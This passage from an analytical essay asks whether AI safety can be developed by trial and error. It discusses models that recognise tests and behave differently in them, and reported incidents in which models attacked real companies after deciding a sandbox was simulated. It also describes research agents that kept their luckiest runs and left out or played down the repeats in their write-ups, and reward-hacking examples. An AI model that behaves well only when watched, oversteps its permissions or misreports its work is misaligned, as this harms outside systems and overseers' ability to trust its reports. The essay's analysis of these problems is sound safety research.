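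The reply is weakest for the failures that worry Soares. The error in Newton's mechanics was present at every speed and grew steadily with speed, so better instruments could detect it early. A model's behaviour may instead change only when it gains a new option. Suppose successive models would each disable their monitoring if they could. As long as they are too weak to succeed but can predict that they would fail, they may never try. The first model able to succeed could then be the first to try, even though developers extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted no attempts.

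## What changes when the subject can tell that it is being tested?

A planet moves the same way whether or not an astronomer is watching, but a language model's input may reveal that someone is testing it, and the model may act differently as a result. Researchers call a model's ability to detect a test *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly in use. It could also take risks in a test that it would avoid elsewhere, because its actions in a simulation harm no one.

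Suppose the file assistant recognises 95% of sandbox tasks as tests and never deletes a backup in those. In tasks it takes for real, it deletes one in 1,000. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises, the developer will find

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

This is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 lost backups per 100,000 tasks. Customers will lose 100 over the same number of tasks. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

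### What models write about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the table's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a summary of earlier work. The figure for GPT-5 comes from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and the rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo's tests give a model opportunities to deceive people or sabotage their work. For the replayed tasks, OpenAI had its models continue real jobs that its employees had given a coding agent.

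| Model | Setting | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests | Up to a third |
| GPT-5 | Apollo's tests | 14% (tests of alignment only) |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed tasks | 9.6% |
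| Various models | The original tasks, in real use | 0.76% |

Awareness of being tested can also change during training. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80%, according to Li and colleagues' summary. In May 2026, Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen (*Scheming research*).

When a model often recognises tests, its good results are hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 36 of 100. Because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

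A model's mention of testing does not prove that awareness of the test changed its behaviour. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often when it mentioned a test across all scenarios combined, but found no consistent link within individual scenarios. Suppose one scenario is obviously a test and gives the model little reason to lie, while another looks real and gives it more reason to lie. Mentions of testing will then correlate with honesty across the two scenarios, even if awareness of the test has no effect on honesty in either.

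Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, but they may still detect them. OpenAI also found that Astra can control the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, which makes Astra's reasoning less reliable as evidence.

### Asking the model and reading its activations

Testers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured success by the chance that a model rates a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best.

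Every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than others, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also lower another's result by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly.

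Researchers who have a model's weights don't have to rely on its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, which differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences in activations gave them a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations. At the best layer in each of the six models, this direction separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7. In checkpoints of the OLMo models, the distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer with fine-tuning.

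But the internal signal hardly matched what the models wrote. The correlation was never above 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. As Barez and colleagues caution, researchers have to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network, since the model may not use it.

### Changing the signal and running the case again

To find out whether a model uses the signal, researchers can change it and rerun the same case, which no psychologist can do with a person's suspicion. They add the direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model writes:

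h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Heidari and colleagues did this with four of their models and had another model score the output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). Pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. So the direction affects what models write about tests, but this experiment did not measure whether they behaved worse when they mistook a test for real use.

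Anthropic has tried the reverse on its own models. Weakening one such signal in Claude Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing, according to a passage of the model's system card that appears in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion thread. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that weakening similar signals made that model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of testing has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

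We can't easily tell whether such a push changes only the model's belief about being tested. The direction may also represent caution or suspicion of the user, which would explain why Mythos Preview helped more with misuse. Strong pushes can damage the model altogether, and one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers at some settings.

A developer could check this by applying the same push to requests that the file assistant already believes are real. If deletions rise just as much, the push has changed something other than that belief. The developer could also apply a random push of the same size to measure how much harm comes from simply disturbing the network.

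### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access to the internet.

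In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had noted in its reasoning that the site "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing there would be wrong if so. It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

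The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so did not work. The model later attacked an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise.

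In July Anthropic thought the first three incidents it had found were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents and withdrawn this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated evidence as real.

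Anthropic then edited the evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the share of reruns in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But its actions hardly changed, and it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

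Whether Opus 4.7 had permission affected its behaviour more than how real the situation seemed. It acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of those reruns involved only harmless reading of pages. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. If researchers had assumed that both models were mistaking reality for a simulation, they would have chosen the wrong remedy for Opus 4.7.

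The reruns also weakened the third incident as evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic had raised that possibility in July because the internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped if they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never if they inserted one that the target was simulated. After a neutral insertion, it stopped 14% of the time, so interrupting the reasoning may have had some effect of its own.

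### What simulated conditions can't settle

Developers have to seal the test environment, because telling the model that it is simulated does not make the test safe. Anthropic suspects that training adds to the problem. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The test therefore can't show whether the newer models would do the same to a real company. But developers can't dismiss the result, because Mythos 5 had previously given the same reason when it was wrong.

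The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Astra. In its simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated had influenced these attacks.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour. They had never included a security exercise that looked real in some ways and artificial in others, and that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". After the incidents, it raised that estimate to "low".

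### Blinding, unobtrusive measures and resets

Doctors and psychologists have long studied subjects who react to being studied. In a blinded drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get an identical-looking dummy pill, so that their expectations affect both groups equally. But all the patients know they are in a trial, and may take their pills more reliably than they would at home. Blinding therefore makes the comparison between the groups more reliable, but does less to help predict how well the drug will work for ordinary patients.

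Likewise, a developer can fairly compare the file assistant with and without a written policy if it is equally likely to recognise a test either way, even if the number of deletions is misleading. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder because Astra mentioned testing more than three times as often in the replayed tasks. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is encouraging, but OpenAI could not leave out tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

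Medical trials also often hide from the assessors which treatment a patient received. AI developers can easily do the same, and may sometimes want to hide the model's explanations too. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't. But for the internal research model, the monitor had to read the model's reasoning to detect the harm.

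Unobtrusive measures give the subject no sign that it is being tested. In a classic example, staff at a Chicago museum could judge how popular an exhibit was by how often they had to replace the worn floor tiles around it. A developer can similarly count lost backups in customers' logs, if privacy rules allow, but only after releasing the model. Replayed tasks are a compromise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real continuation of a task, the model chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

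Researchers can also question a model partway through an experiment without disturbing the rest of it, by asking a copy and letting the original continue. A psychologist who stops to ask a participant whether they suspect anything spoils the rest of the experiment. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By its 250th action, it did so in about 15%.

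A reset doesn't guarantee honest answers, though. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when told that the operators would not read the answer. Later models may also learn about a scenario if descriptions of it enter their training data, much as students learn about a psychologist's trick from each other.

### Tests that nobody can stage safely

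To find out whether a model would seize lasting power over people, a developer would have to give it a real chance to do so. If the model succeeded, people might no longer be able to reset it.

The developer can simulate the chance instead, but the simulation has to convince the model. The file assistant's sandbox needs only a plausible disk. A simulated takeover might need thousands of computers, working banks and officials who reply sensibly for weeks, and a capable model could check them against one another for inconsistencies. Anthropic warns that models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated for its tests to simulate realistically.

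Much simpler scenarios have already failed to pass as real. Anthropic had used three stories in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation for withholding the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often recognised all three stories as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in real situations.

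Developers can offer smaller temptations. OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks and planted an easier way to get the answer, which was to attack a forbidden system. At maximum effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived and that, in at least half the cases, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Even if Astra had not recognised the test, a model that would break the rules only for a large and certain gain has little reason to do so for one answer.

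A developer could try to make a simulated takeover convincing by weakening the model's internal signal that it is in a test. It would then be especially important to know that weakening the signal had changed only the model's belief that it is being tested, because there is no safe real takeover to compare the result with. For the file assistant, the developer can compare the result with carefully monitored real use.

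## Is there time for the science to mature before critical capabilities arrive?

Anthropic needed about two months of reruns to correct its first account of the security incidents. Researchers often get a test or a theory right by finding a mistake and trying again. The number of attempts they get before a model reaches critical capabilities depends on how quickly developers move from one model to the next and how far away those capabilities are.

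### Counting iteration cycles

An iteration cycle is one round of building a model, finding its faults and changing the method for the next one. Outsiders can't see most of this work, but they can count releases using sources such as Epoch AI's list of leading models. The table leaves out small models and minor updates.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) |
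| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra (by October), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 (June), Fable 5.1 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) |

By this count, OpenAI completed seven cycles in two years and Anthropic nine, or about one every three months. But several releases can share the same pretrained model. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-4o was the basis for o1, o3 and o4-mini, and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. A fault from the pretraining data could therefore persist through several releases. If we count only the steps from Claude 4 to Claude 5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-6, a cycle takes a little over a year.

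Development cycles also overlap. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to all users on 9 July 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company was running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra, the next model, less than two weeks later. Anything customers discovered about GPT-5.6 could affect only the later stages of Astra's training.

### How long do forecasters expect it to take?

Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals make the decisions that people make now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

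Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% within one year, and near 50% within three if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). In an interview reported in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. This last estimate is the most relevant here, because developers need a reliable science by the time such a system exists, whether or not it ever attempts a takeover.

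Other forecasts allow more time. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of AI doing every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Their argument is mainly about AI's effects on society, though, and a developer could have a dangerous model long before most businesses have changed how they work.

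Part of the disagreement is about how far to extend recent trends. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow down again. Three years of tenfold growth would turn 12 hours into 12,000, or about six years of full-time work, while threefold growth would produce 324 hours, or about eight weeks.

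Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was much more accurate, as events moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

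This record is a good reason to discount the 2047 date, which also came from a survey of AI researchers. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because most of the forecasts Todd scored were about benchmarks and revenue. The forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output were right. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the company's standard for its employees.

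The theorists Simon and colleagues give a vaguer timetable. They list ten open directions for learning mechanics, from predicting scaling laws to eliminating hyperparameters, and expect major progress "in the coming years". A decade would be quick for a new science, but it would end in 2036, seven years after the period Christiano is worried about. Developers may also be unsure when they have reached the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

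### A toy model of repeated repair

We can see what a given number of cycles might achieve with a toy model. Its numbers are invented, and its only purpose is to show which assumptions matter. Suppose that today's models have 512 serious faults, that critical capabilities are 36 months away and that each cycle takes four months, which is closer to the gap between releases than to the gap between whole generations. Developers then have nine rounds. If they remove half the faults in each round, one in 512 remains:

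512 × (1/2)⁹ = 1

But a new model can do new things, and so can go wrong in new ways. If each generation also adds four faults, the number of faults *F* changes from one round to the next according to

F(n+1) = F(n)/2 + 4

Once there are eight faults, developers remove four in each round and the new model adds four, so the number settles near eight however long they continue.

| Rounds | No new faults | Four new faults every round | Four, then half as many each round | Four, then twice as many each round |
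|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 3 | 64 | 71 | 67 | 85 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 179 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1,366 |

The result depends mainly on the assumption about new faults. With four new faults a round, doubling the available time to 72 months lowers the final number only from nine to eight. Better repairs help more, but not enough. The number settles at the new faults per round divided by the share of faults that developers remove each round, so about five would remain if they removed three quarters each time. To get close to zero, developers have to change their methods so that new models start with fewer new faults, which a theory of training could help them do.

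The real record is too short to tell which column applies. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than its predecessor and Astra less often, but we can't tell from a count of flagged tasks how many separate faults caused the flags.

The toy model also assumes that developers can see every fault and that all faults are equally easy to repair. If a fault appears only in a model with critical capabilities, earlier rounds of repair will not fix it, however many there are.

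### Does understanding help capability first?

Nate Soares expects the research itself to shorten the time available. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he accepts that people could probably work out what happens inside AI systems if they had long enough. But he thinks they will learn how to make these systems much more capable before they learn how to make them safe, which he calls a problem of ordering. For example, a researcher who understands a network may notice that two parts do the same work and build a more efficient network. Researchers who follow this route would somehow have to stop work on capabilities just as their discoveries made that work easier and cheaper.

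Some evidence supports him. Developers already use muP, the rule for transferring settings from small models to large ones, to train large models more cheaply. Simon and colleagues' practical goals for their theory include less tuning and better design of training data, which would help any developer build stronger models even if nobody uses the theory to make them safer.

Suppose critical capabilities lie 42 points above today's best models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, developers would reach the threshold in three years, or nine four-month rounds of development. If a discovery doubled the gain in each round, they would reach it during the fifth. The number of rounds depends on how much capability each one adds, so shorter rounds with the same gain would bring developers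 to the threshold sooner without restoring the lost rounds.

Quintin Pope, replying to Soares, expects the opposite order, with developers having an aligned model before they have one capable of destroying civilisation. He thinks human values are easy for a model to learn and use in its decisions. Soares agrees a capable AI will know what people want, but doubts it will care. Ordinary tests can't easily settle this, because a model that only knows what people want may give the same answers as one that cares.

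### Where trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that research should focus on cases where trial and error does not work. He reasoned that developers will probably fix a problem if they can see it and try again, so disasters will mostly come from cases where they cannot notice the problem or cannot try again.

People often fear that trial and error will fail because capabilities grow so fast that developers get no second attempt, or because a model deliberately behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Wentworth points out that it can also fail in more ordinary ways. Developers may train a model until they stop seeing a problem, and thereby teach it to hide the problem. Suppose they train the file assistant using a program that checks whether a backup file still exists. The assistant could learn to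 replace each backup with an empty file of the same name. Recorded losses would fall to zero, and every further round of training would make the trick more reliable.

People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI how to build a simple fusion generator and gets a working design. They never ask whether the design also makes it easy to build a bomb, so testing the generator would not reveal the danger.

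Wentworth's argument does not show that such cases are likely. Someone who thinks trial and error has a 90% chance of working could still accept it, because most of the remaining danger would lie in the other 10%. But the argument weakens the case for judging safety by the number of faults developers have fixed, since that count leaves out hidden faults.

### Learning from smaller failures

People who trust in iteration reply that developers take intermediate steps between testing a model in a sandbox and deploying a system that could take over the world. They can release a model to a few customers first, limit what it may do, and extend its permissions as evidence accumulates. The file assistant could begin by proposing deletions for the owner to approve, then delete only temporary files, and get access to the whole disk a year later. Each step exposes some faults while people can still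 undo the damage.

Small failures have also changed what companies do. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in a related incident, OpenAI also extended its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to that incident.

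Customers push in the same direction. A business won't give an agent access to its files if the agent regularly loses them, so a developer can earn money by making it reliable. This pressure works well for common faults but less well for a fault that affects one customer in a million, because the other customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Competition also rewards companies for releasing models early, which leaves less time to look for rare faults.

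These replies are convincing for failures that occur in both weak and strong models, but less so for a model that behaves well only because it lacks the power to behave badly. Soares expects people's first theory of AI to fail in that second case.

### Can AI do the research?

If AI systems could do most of the research, the science might mature much faster than other sciences have. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that it could also work on safety. It reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the growth in this use by what it would cost at list prices.

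The agents' success rate is more useful evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone.

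These were mostly pieces of larger projects that people had designed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to do a whole project. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Adjusted for training time, GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement was 15% of the human method's. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

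Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Researchers had to check everything by hand, which cancelled some of the benefit of using AI. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still failed to match its results, so they also had trouble carrying out a good idea.

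AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two projects are a small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, unlike most benchmarks, the study tested judgement about what is worth trying and what counts as an answer.

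Anthropic got a more encouraging result in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which studied how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. This is a safety problem because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers measured how far each method closed the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one. In seven days, human researchers closed 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

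The agents had a numerical score to improve, and some tried to get a high score without solving the problem. Their best method also worked on new mathematics problems and, less well, on programming problems, but it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a full-size Claude model. Agents can therefore search quickly for better safety methods once people have found a way to score them, but one that scores well in a small experiment may not work on a large model.

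### Why results that are hard to check gain least

Epoch AI found clear acceleration in AI progress mainly in mathematics and programming. Companies can check answers in these fields automatically, so they can train models on them with reinforcement learning. It is harder to automatically check a judgement, such as whether an explanation of a neural network is correct.

Automatic checking also makes unreliable researchers useful. Suppose an AI attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds. If a program can identify the successes at almost no cost, each success costs about $200. If an expert has to check every attempt, at $1,000 each, a success costs $20,200, nearly all of it for checking.

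An expert who makes mistakes when checking proposals causes a further problem. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 will be right. If the expert approves all of these and also 5% of the wrong ones, about 48 wrong proposals get through, and almost half of the approved proposals are wrong. Agents that select their luckiest results make this worse, because they produce wrong answers that look most like right ones.

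Much work on capabilities is easy to check, since a developer can see whether a new model scores higher. Some safety work is also easy to check. An agent can show in an afternoon that a new instruction reduces deletions in the file assistant's sandbox, and researchers can plant a known fault in a model and score automated auditors by whether they find it. But nobody can immediately check the claim that a much more capable successor to the assistant will protect backups when it has a reason not to.

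This difference could make Soares's ordering problem worse. Suppose agents speed up tasks tenfold wherever people can easily check the results. If such tasks make up 90% of capabilities work, that work takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 19% as long as before and goes about five times as fast. If they make up only half of safety work, that work takes 55% as long and goes less than twice as fast. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how automation could speed up both fields and still leave safety further behind.

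Patel reports that Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. People would then have to judge a solution they could not have found themselves, while models were changing faster than ever.

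### Buying time

Developers could also slow down, and in 2026 OpenAI did so briefly. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Together, the pauses lasted about 25 days, roughly a fifth of a four-month cycle.

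OpenAI used the August pause to secure its training environments and extend its monitoring. That makes experiments safer, but few research programmes can produce a new theory in two weeks. The pause also covered only part of the company's work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. Over the following week, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Pausing work on one model may therefore delay that model without slowing the company much.

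Some people inside the industry want AI companies to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on companies to do so voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Christiano wants companies to stop work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He argues that China could otherwise steal a powerful system during a period of rapid progress, and American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if their own models were getting out of control.

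A longer pause would help with the ordering problem if it stopped the development of stronger models and let research on existing ones continue. In the toy model, each new generation adds four faults, so without new generations, three rounds of repair would reduce eight faults to one. Researchers could run most of the cheap experiments on models that already exist. But they could not study faults that occur only in stronger models, and they would still have to decide whether their theory was good enough for development to resume.

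Competitors limit how long one company can wait. If the best open-weight models stay about three months behind the closed ones, a company that pauses alone has less than one four-month round before anyone can download a model as capable as its own.
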